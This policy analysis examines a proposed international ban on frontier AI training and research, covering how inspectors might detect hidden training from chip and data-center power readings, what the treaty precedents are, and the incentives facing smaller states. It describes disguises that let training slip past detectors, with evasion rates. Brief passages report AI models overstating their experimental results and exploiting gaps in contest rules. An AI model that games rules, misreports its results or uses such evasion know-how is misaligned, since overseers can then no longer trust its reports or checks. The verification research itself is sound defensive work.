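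A ban would also have some effect without verification, because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors want legal products. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed proportionally, to 10% of its earlier rate, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 12%. After five years, a training run at the cap would then be equivalent to one of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the original methods, instead of 2.4 × 10²⁶. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since researchers often duplicate each other's work and losing nine out of ten of them would reduce progress by less than nine tenths. Even so, an imperfect ban could keep a cap useful for years longer.

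### When AI does the research

These calculations assume that people do the research, but OpenAI's agents already do part of it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models.

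Completing set tasks is different from having a new idea. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test of invention. Two models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they did not fully solve the task and already knew about the human method.

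As of late 2026, AI does more to increase what a small team can do than to replace the team. That is enough to weaken a ban that relies on watching a few thousand people, because a secret project would need to recruit fewer of them. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need only chips. AI systems that do research can be copied, and states can't interview them, offer them asylum or track their job changes as they could with human researchers. But inspectors could monitor software intensively with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people.

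Could AI research speed itself up even if the number of chips stayed fixed? Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives two conditions, both of which have to hold:

efficiency: λη / β > 1

capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ is how well effort adds up when many researchers work in parallel. η is how fast the research output of each chip rises as the technology improves, and μ is how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as it improves. σ is how easily more of one kind of research task can make up for less of another. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for the first expression and 3.45 for the second. Both are above 1, but the first only barely, and both conditions held in 49% of simulations.

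A state that froze its chips and let AI keep looking for better methods would therefore face roughly even odds of accelerating progress. The odds under an enforced training cap should be lower, because Tadepalli leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, gives another reason to doubt that progress would accelerate: millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

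Public models, which no state can withdraw, are not far behind closed ones. Closed models first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score after both models that failed Epoch's test of invention had been released. General scores don't measure research skill, but public models can probably already do many of the routine tasks in OpenAI's count, and probably can't yet invent important methods on their own. Tadepalli's model also implies that even a very large number of copies of a weak model can't replace a better one, because some tasks would be too hard for any of them.

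Some useful experiments are also small enough to run on one machine. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which three closed models tried to shorten the training of a simple image classifier on a single A100, an older and slower chip than the H100. Claude Fable 5 did best, both at the task and at exploiting gaps in its rules. The task is much simpler than designing a frontier model, as the organizers say, but inspectors would have no realistic way to find someone running a similar experiment with a public model.

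*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments should act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Training such a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few, and a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy.

### Earlier attempts to restrict research

The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. The convention had no routine inspections, and much of the work looked like ordinary microbiology from outside. Western governments learned a great deal about the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992. Pasechnik's case supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but it also shows how long a state may have to wait for one. The Soviet program employed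 many thousands of people, while an AI project could employ far fewer and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that scientists will accept limits on their own work when they are unsure whether they can contain the results. But the biologists gave up only a few experiments and could continue the rest of their research, whereas Article VIII would end the main line of work at several of the world's most valuable companies. The biologists also didn't have to convince a rival government that they intended to keep their promise.

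Nuclear secrecy lasted longer and had the force of law. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a case against a magazine in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. The act is a good precedent for stopping publication but a poor one for a research ban, since the United States kept secrets to continue its own research. Nuclear weapons also need uranium or plutonium, so a stolen idea was never enough to build one. Scher notes that AI secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to protect.

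The most encouraging case comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, when Western governments worried that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, paid these scientists to do peaceful research and kept them in touch with colleagues abroad. A similar offer to AI researchers would be cheap because it would only need to reach the few who matter most, though a government would be competing with some of the highest salaries in the world.

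### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that a ban on training alone would fail, so a state that wants to prevent superintelligence has to accept restrictions on research too. They would keep the research ban narrow and leave applied research alone. Barnett similarly argues that without some limits on research, governments could probably not restrain AI for more than a few months. Some people in the industry also want rules. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, which fall well short of a ban on research.

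The ban probably would not stay narrow. Under the draft, the Research Controls division could change the definition of restricted research and would be expected to do so as the technology changes. Officials would have a strong reason to ban too much, because wrongly allowing a dangerous method could cause a disaster, while nobody would see the loss from banning a harmless one.

The second objection concerns surveillance. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some of their offices. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already have many of these powers, and that narrow mandates, transparency and control by several states would reduce the danger. They add that the present course is worse, because a company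 that built a superintelligence it could control might put unrivaled power in the hands of one to ten people.

That last reply persuades only someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Their better reply for everyone else is that monitoring a few thousand specialists now could avoid having to monitor everyone's computer later. But this depends on the ban working. If secret research continued, citizens would end up with both kinds of surveillance.

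### Which parts of the promise a rival could trust

A government could show convincingly that it had stopped funding frontier research, that its universities no longer taught or published it, and that its large companies had moved their staff to other work. These changes happen in public and involve too many people to fake. Together with the approved list, they would end the open exchange of methods that every developer now benefits from, including developers in countries that never signed.

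It could not rule out that a dozen people in a military laboratory were testing ideas on 16 chips. Barnett points out that a state unwilling to admit inspectors to its military data centers may be just as unwilling to open its classified research, and that its rivals would then worry whether or not there was anything to find. Interviews would help less in the countries where they mattered most, because the draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, and few people would accuse their own government in front of its officials.

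While the agreement held, a state with such a laboratory could not use its discoveries on declared chips without showing the code to inspectors. The danger to rivals would come if the state broke out of the agreement. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 59 days for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but with methods ten times as efficient, the state would get the same model in six days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need 1.6 years instead of 16. Secret research therefore shortens the warning that other states would get, and they could not tell by how much.

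States could allow for this by setting the cap and the chip limits as if some secret progress were being made, and by tightening them on a fixed schedule unless the council agreed otherwise. An American or Chinese veto could not then keep an outdated cap in place. But members that had kept their word would have to give up more every year.

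## Can forbidden training be spotted among permitted work?

Inspectors who have found a state's chips still need to know what the chips are doing. Under the MIRI draft, a declared data center could run existing models for customers, train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP and, with permission, train small new models. A forbidden training run would use the same chips for the same kind of arithmetic.

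An inspector who could read all the code would be able to tell forbidden training from permitted work, but code and weights are what companies and governments most want to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI suggest that governments may one day guard them as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Several research groups therefore tried in 2026 to recognize training without reading code, mostly from its electricity use.

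### How training differs from running a model

A model produces each token by passing its input through the network once, in what is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and then an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The update moves a lot of data through memory but involves little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. A chip used only to answer questions does not show this dip.

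Large training runs also make a cluster's power draw rise and fall regularly, because thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because customers' requests arrive at irregular times and servers regroup them at every step. The exchange of results would be a clear sign of training, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it happens on the internal network, which outsiders cannot see.

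Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which is inference. *RollPacker* (2025), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, reports that one job spent 71% of its time on attempts, 7% on scoring them and 22% on updating the model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) puts the share of time spent on attempts at 49% to 58%. According to *SortedRL* (2026), memory speed limits these attempts, just as it does when a model serves customers. For about half the time or more, a chip doing reinforcement learning therefore works much like one serving a chatbot.

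In reinforcement learning, developers can also run the model's attempts at tasks on separate chips from those that update the model, as Cursor's partner Fireworks AI did for Composer 2. The chips running the attempts never update a model, so even a perfect detector would classify their work as inference. Inspectors would have to find the updates at the site where they take place. The main detection studies of 2026 did not test reinforcement learning.

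### Sensors on single chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models during training and inference, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The probe took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many.

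Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised the lower figures to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which a determined government might accept.

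In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used the chips' built-in instruments. Nvidia chips can report nine quantities every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers used 1,404 runs on nine types of chip to train a classifier, which told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of harmless work. For each type of chip they left out of its training data, it was more than 99% accurate on undisguised work.

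They also played attacker and defender for five rounds, inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them. In the hardest round, the attacker could study the classifier, which caught only 43% to 87% of training hidden by disguises it hadn't been trained on. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% when training was spread over several chips. This result is more relevant to large runs, which need thousands of chips.

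However, the built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chips report through a tamper-proof channel, which does not exist yet. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. Nobody has shown that one probe can cover many chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips might need 100,000 probes.

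### One meter for a whole data center

A meter on the main power supply would be much easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the readings from such a meter. The rhythm of training drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for tracking a signal whose frequency drifts. It splits a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only slowly.

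In the simulated data center, one main job took 90% of the power used for AI, while small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The method recognized training in at least 96% of the recordings where it was the main job, and raised a false alarm in 1% of those where the main job was inference. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough.

The researchers tried eight disguises, and only one kind often worked. At its most effective, it hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In an experiment with a small language model, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

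However, the meter detects a rhythm, and activities other than training can produce a similar one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, and classifiers built on the same kind of signal mistook each for training at least 97% of the time. They included a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, a chip's power controller switching back and forth, and a model receiving requests at regular intervals, all of which could occur at a site that complies with the agreement. Inspectors could keep a list of each site's harmless rhythms, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments.

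All this evidence comes from simulation. Published measurements support the model of training power, but the researchers built the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. The false-alarm rate at a working site could therefore be quite different.

### Checking work against a declaration

Inspectors could check whether work looks like what the operator declared, rather than whether it looks like training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector could review the code once while recording the chips' power draw, then check only that later power draw matches the recording.

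Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU. The detector learned only from permitted work (reading prompts, producing answers and idling). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

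The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would notice that at once. But if training had got into the recordings, the detector could miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not notice the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors control how the recordings are made and test the detector with their own training runs. The recordings should also cover several days, since a detector using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

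Forbidden training is harder to spot if an agreement allows some fine-tuning, because the detector's reference recordings would have to include the permitted fine-tuning too. In one of Kimpson's tests, training made up 7% of the recordings from which the detector learned, and the detector then failed to flag any part of a separate fine-tuning run. States could avoid this problem by reserving certain chips for permitted training and letting inspectors watch those chips more closely.

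An alarm would show only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI programs kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. The experiment also used only one small model on one chip. A commercial data center runs many models under changing demand and would have to record every kind of work it does.

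### What a 3% error rate means

Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks, ten of them while forbidden training is under way. Their detector catches all ten cases but also wrongly flags 3% of harmless work, roughly the rate Rahman and Tajdari found. The other 9,990 checks would then produce about 300 false alarms, so only ten of the roughly 310 alarms would be real.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
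|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If each check takes 30 seconds, a data center with 10,000 chips can run 10,000 checks in that time. A 3% false alarm rate would then produce 300 false alarms every 30 seconds. No government could investigate that many, or accuse a rival on the basis of a single alarm.

Repeating the check helps, but less than it would if errors were independent, because a harmless program that looks like training once will probably look like it again. With independent errors, three false alarms in a row would occur only 0.0027% of the time. The simulated power meter partly accounts for repeated errors by combining a whole day of readings from each site. At its false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, 100 sites would produce one false alarm every ten days, which inspectors could manage.

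False alarms also threaten secrecy. An operator might have to show inspectors its code to prove that an alarm was false, so a rival could learn about the code even if nobody had cheated. After enough false alarms, a state might refuse further inspections, and inspectors might stop taking alarms seriously.

### Other ways to check, and what they reveal

Scher and Thiergart compare power monitoring with several alternatives. They stress that inspectors' access can often make up for missing technology. The table combines their estimates, which date from November 2024, with the results of 2026:

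| Method | Readiness | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site who read the code | Possible now | Potentially everything, including weights and training methods |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Existing technology with small changes | How the chips are connected |
| External power sensors | Prototypes for single chips, simulation for whole sites | When and how hard the chips work, possibly more |
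| Built-in chip readings | The readings exist, a tamper-proof channel does not | Power, temperature and memory use |
| Chips that can run models but hardly train them | One to four years | Almost nothing |
| Records of all work, with samples re-run | Records within a year, re-running at least two years | In principle, only whether the records are true |
| Secure processors beside the chips | About two years for the simplest version | Only what the agreed rules let them report |
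| Fingerprints of network traffic | A design, not yet built | The fingerprints and their timing |

Slow connections are the most practical of these for a near-term agreement. An operator could give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the rest of the data center. The group could still run models that answer text questions, but it could not usefully join a larger training run, whatever code it ran. The slow connections might also rule out work with images or video. They would not be enough to enforce MIRI's limits, because at the speed MIRI assumes, 128 H100s on their own reach 10²³ FLOP in nine days and 10²⁴ in three months.

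Chips specialized for inference would be the least intrusive option, but some of today's can also train models, so manufacturers would have to deliberately make future ones bad at training.

Re-running a sample of jobs would give much more detail. The operator would record everything needed to repeat each job, including the code and data. A data center trusted by both sides would repeat a random selection and report only whether the results matched. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much work the operator does. If a share p of the records is false, inspectors who make k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If 0.1% are false, 3,200 checks give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one.

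This calculation comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which describes a device designed to make such records harder to falsify. The device would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves a data center. Inspectors would keep the fingerprints and could later demand that the operator produce the matching data in a secure facility, though they would not see the data themselves. If guards had closed every other route, the device would make it hard to send out the results of hidden work, but it would not prevent the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

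Power sensors may expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. The risk should be much lower with a meter that reads a whole building's power twice a second than with a probe that takes millions of readings a second, so states could agree on a maximum reading speed.

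Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues expect tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to reduce the number of inspections later. States would therefore have to accept the most intrusive checks at the start, when they trusted one another least.

### Can anyone verify a total?

The draft limits total training compute, but the detectors only show whether training is taking place. At any given moment, a legal fine-tuning run looks the same as one about to exceed 10²³ FLOP. The runs differ in how many chips they use and for how long. Inspectors who knew which chips were training, and for how long, could use the chips' speed to estimate an upper limit on the compute used. But if training stopped and later resumed, they would need records or code to know whether it was the same model.

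Every operation takes energy, but the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that the energy used per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers. Even at a fixed precision, it varied twofold.

In tests, hidden work equal to 41% of what a chip could do at full speed passed unnoticed. In theory, the hidden work could reach 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use lower precision than declared, which lets chips work faster. The theoretical maximum falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work, observe the chip's operating conditions and make strong assumptions about the hidden work. Inspectors cannot yet observe the operating conditions reliably.

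Even 5.9% of a large data center is a lot of computing power. The researchers did not extend their calculation to whole sites, but if the same share applied to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could hide the work of 5,900 chips, enough to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. At 41%, it could hide the work of 41,000 chips and reach the cap in seven hours.

Scher and Thiergart call the alternative compute accounting. The operator proves what its chips did for enough of the time that too little remains for a forbidden run. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so it would have to account for 97% of its capacity to rule out a run at the cap. A site with 100,000 would have to account for 99.97%, or 99.997% to rule out a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP. Even honest records may not be that exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.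 So for now, nobody can verify a large site's total FLOP count without reading the code, though re-running samples might eventually make this possible at a small site.

### How large a run could inspectors catch today?

If the simulation is accurate, a power meter could detect an undisguised run at the cap within minutes, as long as the run was the site's main job and no other large training was allowed. A disguised run takes longer to detect and may finish first. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run at the cap takes 2.8 hours, or 5.4 hours with the most effective disguise, which required 93% more computing. The simulated method caught 75% of such runs within six hours, so about one in four would finish undetected.

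A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same cluster more than a day even without a disguise. The chance of catching it would then be about 87%, and longer observation would add little, because the method would probably never detect most of the remaining runs. Power metering alone is therefore reasonably reliable only against disguised runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and even that depends on a simulation that did not include reinforcement learning. That threshold is ten times MIRI's cap on new models and 100 times its limit on post-training. To enforce the lower limits today, states would have to either let a rival's inspectors read their code or divide their chips into small, isolated groups.

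## What is a promise worth from a state that could not build frontier AI anyway?

Most states have no prospect of training a frontier model soon. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of training a leading model grows 2- to 3.5-fold a year. Almost any other state that signed the MIRI draft would mostly be promising not to do something it was not going to do anyway.

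Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about what such promises achieve. States keep most of the treaties they sign, either because treaties restrain them or because they sign only the treaties they find easy to keep.

### Do treaties restrain states or sort them?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare signing a treaty to a school orchestra's choice of music. An orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% may still play few wrong notes if it switches to easier pieces, so counting its mistakes does not show whether rehearsals matter. Similarly, a high rate of compliance may only show that states chose easy treaties. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

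"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" argues that treaties need enforcement when they require states to change their behavior a lot. In the paper's model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Each can hold the other to a 5% cut just by threatening to suspend the deal for two periods if the other cheats. But even a threat to end the deal forever supports a cut of only about 37%.

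They also reviewed American arms agreements since 1945 and found few deep ones. SALT II, for example, limited the two superpowers' missile launchers and bombers but left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty was far more ambitious, but its members often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan cheated systematically. The cuts at the end of the Cold War were deep too, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to say what it would have done without an agreement. By this measure, a promise not to train frontier models is deep for the United States but shallow for most of the world.

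*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) tests its title question with data on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. Across up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and other states in 76%. But many signatories had changed their behavior before signing. The share with restrictions began to drop sharply about four years beforehand, from 70% to 31%. The Fund usually urged a country to sign only after it had reduced or removed its restrictions.

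Von Stein then estimated together which states sign and how signatories and other states behave. The method allows for hidden causes, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, that make a state more likely both to sign and to comply. After this correction, signing seemed to have little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, only governments that intend to comply will sign, but the promise can still keep them complying when they are later tempted to break it. An earlier study by Simmons had found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, compared with 13 points in von Stein's model. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for hidden causes from von Stein's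 model, the effect rose only to about 16 points. Most of the difference therefore came from other choices, such as how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

In their own test, they paired countries that signed with countries that did not but had the same average record of restrictions over the previous four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 43.1. Pairing corrects only for differences that researchers can measure, and they had only rough signs of a government's intentions, such as its openness to foreign capital.

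The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) raises the same question and is more like the MIRI draft. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu sought a better estimate. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with similar non-members. Members had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

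A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse that result. CSIS still doubts that statistics can settle the question, because governments that want nuclear weapons have strong reason to hide it. The treaty changes nothing for a state that never wanted them, but it can restrain one that wanted them and joined under pressure, or one whose new leaders regret an earlier government's signature, because expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. Most states without frontier AI prospects now resemble those that never wanted nuclear weapons, so their signatures would mainly matter if their ambitions or abilities changed.

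### Which states would need paying?

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the NPT as a purchase. Suppose nuclear weapons are worth z to a state in a local rivalry and cost c to build, and other states impose a penalty d if it stays out of the treaty. The state joins and complies only if it receives a payment a that satisfies

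a ≥ z − c − d

If z is 10, c is 4 and d is 2, the state needs a payment of 4. If building the weapons would cost 30 instead of 4, the right-hand side is −22 and the state joins without payment.

Mexico, Senegal, Morocco and several other states ratified the NPT quickly, and Verdier thinks some states would have accepted much less than the treaty offered. The United States had to deal with South Korea separately. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its military presence there. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists six states with active weapons programs that initially stayed out of the treaty. Argentina, one of the six, called it "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

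If every state gets the same offer, it has to be large enough for the state that needs the most. Suppose three states need benefits worth 0, 2 and 6 to sign. A uniform offer has to give each of them 6, for a total of 18, while separate deals total 8 plus the effort of negotiating them. For AI, this favors modest common benefits for all signatories and separate deals with the few that have something to give up.

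### What such a state can withhold

A state without leading developers may still control things that other countries' developers need, such as land and electricity. At about a kilowatt per chip, a 100-megawatt site could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two months.

Malaysia has no leading AI developer, but American and Chinese companies use large data centers there, many of them in the southern state of Johor. The delays Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas computing suggest how much host countries could slow a developer by withholding computing together. One host acting alone would achieve less, because its customers could move to a neighboring country.

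The MIRI draft covers everything on a signatory's territory, so a state that hosts foreign-owned clusters would have to put them under inspection if it signed, and it might lose investment. If it promised only that its own government would not train large models, those clusters could keep operating as before.

States can also control chips that pass through their ports or that local companies resell. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Such a rule reduces a state's trade somewhat and adds some work for its customs officers. Smugglers can change routes, so the rule works better if neighboring states have one too.

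Researchers can relocate more easily than data centers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. They expect controls on AI to weaken as experts move to the countries that offer the best pay and equipment. If the United States and China banned frontier research, a third country could try to attract some of the few hundred people who matter most. By promising not to recruit them, that country would give up little now but more after a ban, when recruiting them might be its best chance of building an AI industry.

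Finally, a state can promise not to enter the race later. This promise has value because a state that seems irrelevant when an agreement begins could still bring it down. Finke describes a country outside an agreement that starts far behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the signatories' limit. Other states might have little warning, since the fastest-built frontier data center so far took around four months. Finke also thinks that if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories, this could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under treaty law, which would give members a legal ground to withdraw.

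### How public models change the judgment

A state with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would have cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, would need 16 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It gives up nothing by promising not to attempt one. But if it started from a public model, it could match the computing Cursor is estimated to have used for Composer 2 in about 200 days. It would reach MIRI's limit on post-training in 28 hours, so a promise to respect that limit would affect it almost immediately.

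In Verdier's formula, public models reduce c, the cost of building something useful. If c falls from 30 to 3 while z stays at 10 and d at 2, the payment the state needs rises from 0 to 5. That probably exaggerates the change. z would fall too, because an adapted public model is worth less than a frontier model. Many governments also lack the engineers and training tasks that Cursor had.

The state's promise could also require it to give up more over time. If training methods improved threefold a year, after three years the same 1,000 chips could do in about seven months what would take them 16 years today. It is therefore easier to collect signatures early, while governments have little to give up, than after they have chips and plans.

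The promise would also be worth more to other states, because a small state that improved a public model could publish the result and make everyone else's restraint less valuable.

### Paying for nothing, or for new programs

Paying $50 million a year to each of 150 states that had changed nothing would cost $7.5 billion a year and would not change the number of frontier training runs.

Paying only states that cancel a program could be worse, because it gives other states a reason to start one. Suppose a government can set up a credible program for $200 million and expects a 50% chance of receiving $1 billion to stop. On average it gains $300 million, even if it never wanted a model. Verdier's formula cannot show this problem because it assumes everyone knows what each state wants and what its program would cost. South Korea received its American promise after announcing that it would buy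 the French plant. Even if South Korea was not bluffing, other governments could conclude that announcing a program brings concessions.

Without a cutoff date, any state could qualify for payments by spending enough on chips, power contracts and staff. Payers could limit this by counting only what a state had before anyone proposed payments, though that would be unfair to a state that made genuine plans later.

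Instead of cash, they could also offer benefits that support permitted uses of AI. Reliable access to closed models would appeal to many governments after the disruption in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July.

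A guarantee against another cutoff would remove one reason for a national AI program if governments believed it, but they might not. Woodward and Rogoyski say Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others access to GPS in a crisis, and that it did so despite decades of alliance with the United States.

### Telling an empty pledge from a useful one

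A payer can look at the terms of the pledge as well as what the state has already bought, built or hosted. The pledge should cover everyone on the state's territory, set a limit low enough for the state to reach, and let others check compliance. It should also be hard for the next government to abandon quietly. A pledge about hosting or transit is worth more if neighboring states make it too.

| What the state controls | Pledge that changes little | Pledge that could matter |
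|---|---|---|
| Sites and electricity | Its own government will not train large models | All large data centers, including foreign-owned ones, declare their chips and admit inspectors |
| Chip transit and resale | It opposes smuggling | It requires permits and shares customs records with inspectors |
| Researchers | Its universities will not do frontier research | It will not fund or host research that the agreement bans |
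| Its own later entry | It will not attempt a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | It will keep post-training below 10²³ FLOP and give a year's notice before leaving |

The pledges in the last column involve work or lost business that a payer can measure, such as customs checks, inspections and canceled data center contracts. The payer could cover those costs year by year and pay nothing for the absence of a frontier program. A state with no chips, data centers or researchers should still be able to sign without payment, since the others would lose little by letting it sign, and its pledge might restrain a later government that had all three.

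## What would armed forces and intelligence services have to give up?

A government may accept limits on its companies but refuse them for its armed forces. AI laws often exempt national security, and an agreement that covered it would let a rival's inspectors into secret data centers. How much the armed forces would lose depends on what they now use AI models for and whether that work needs more computing power than the draft agreements allow.

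### What armed forces use now

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model meant to process intelligence and answer military questions. They adapted it from an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported the work that November. The researchers had not said whether anyone was using the model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but that made little difference once the weights were public.

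Three days after that report, Meta opened Llama to American national security users. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reports that these users included more than a dozen agencies and contractors. One of them, Lockheed Martin (2024), announced that it had built Llama into a tool that searches large amounts of data on the company's own premises.

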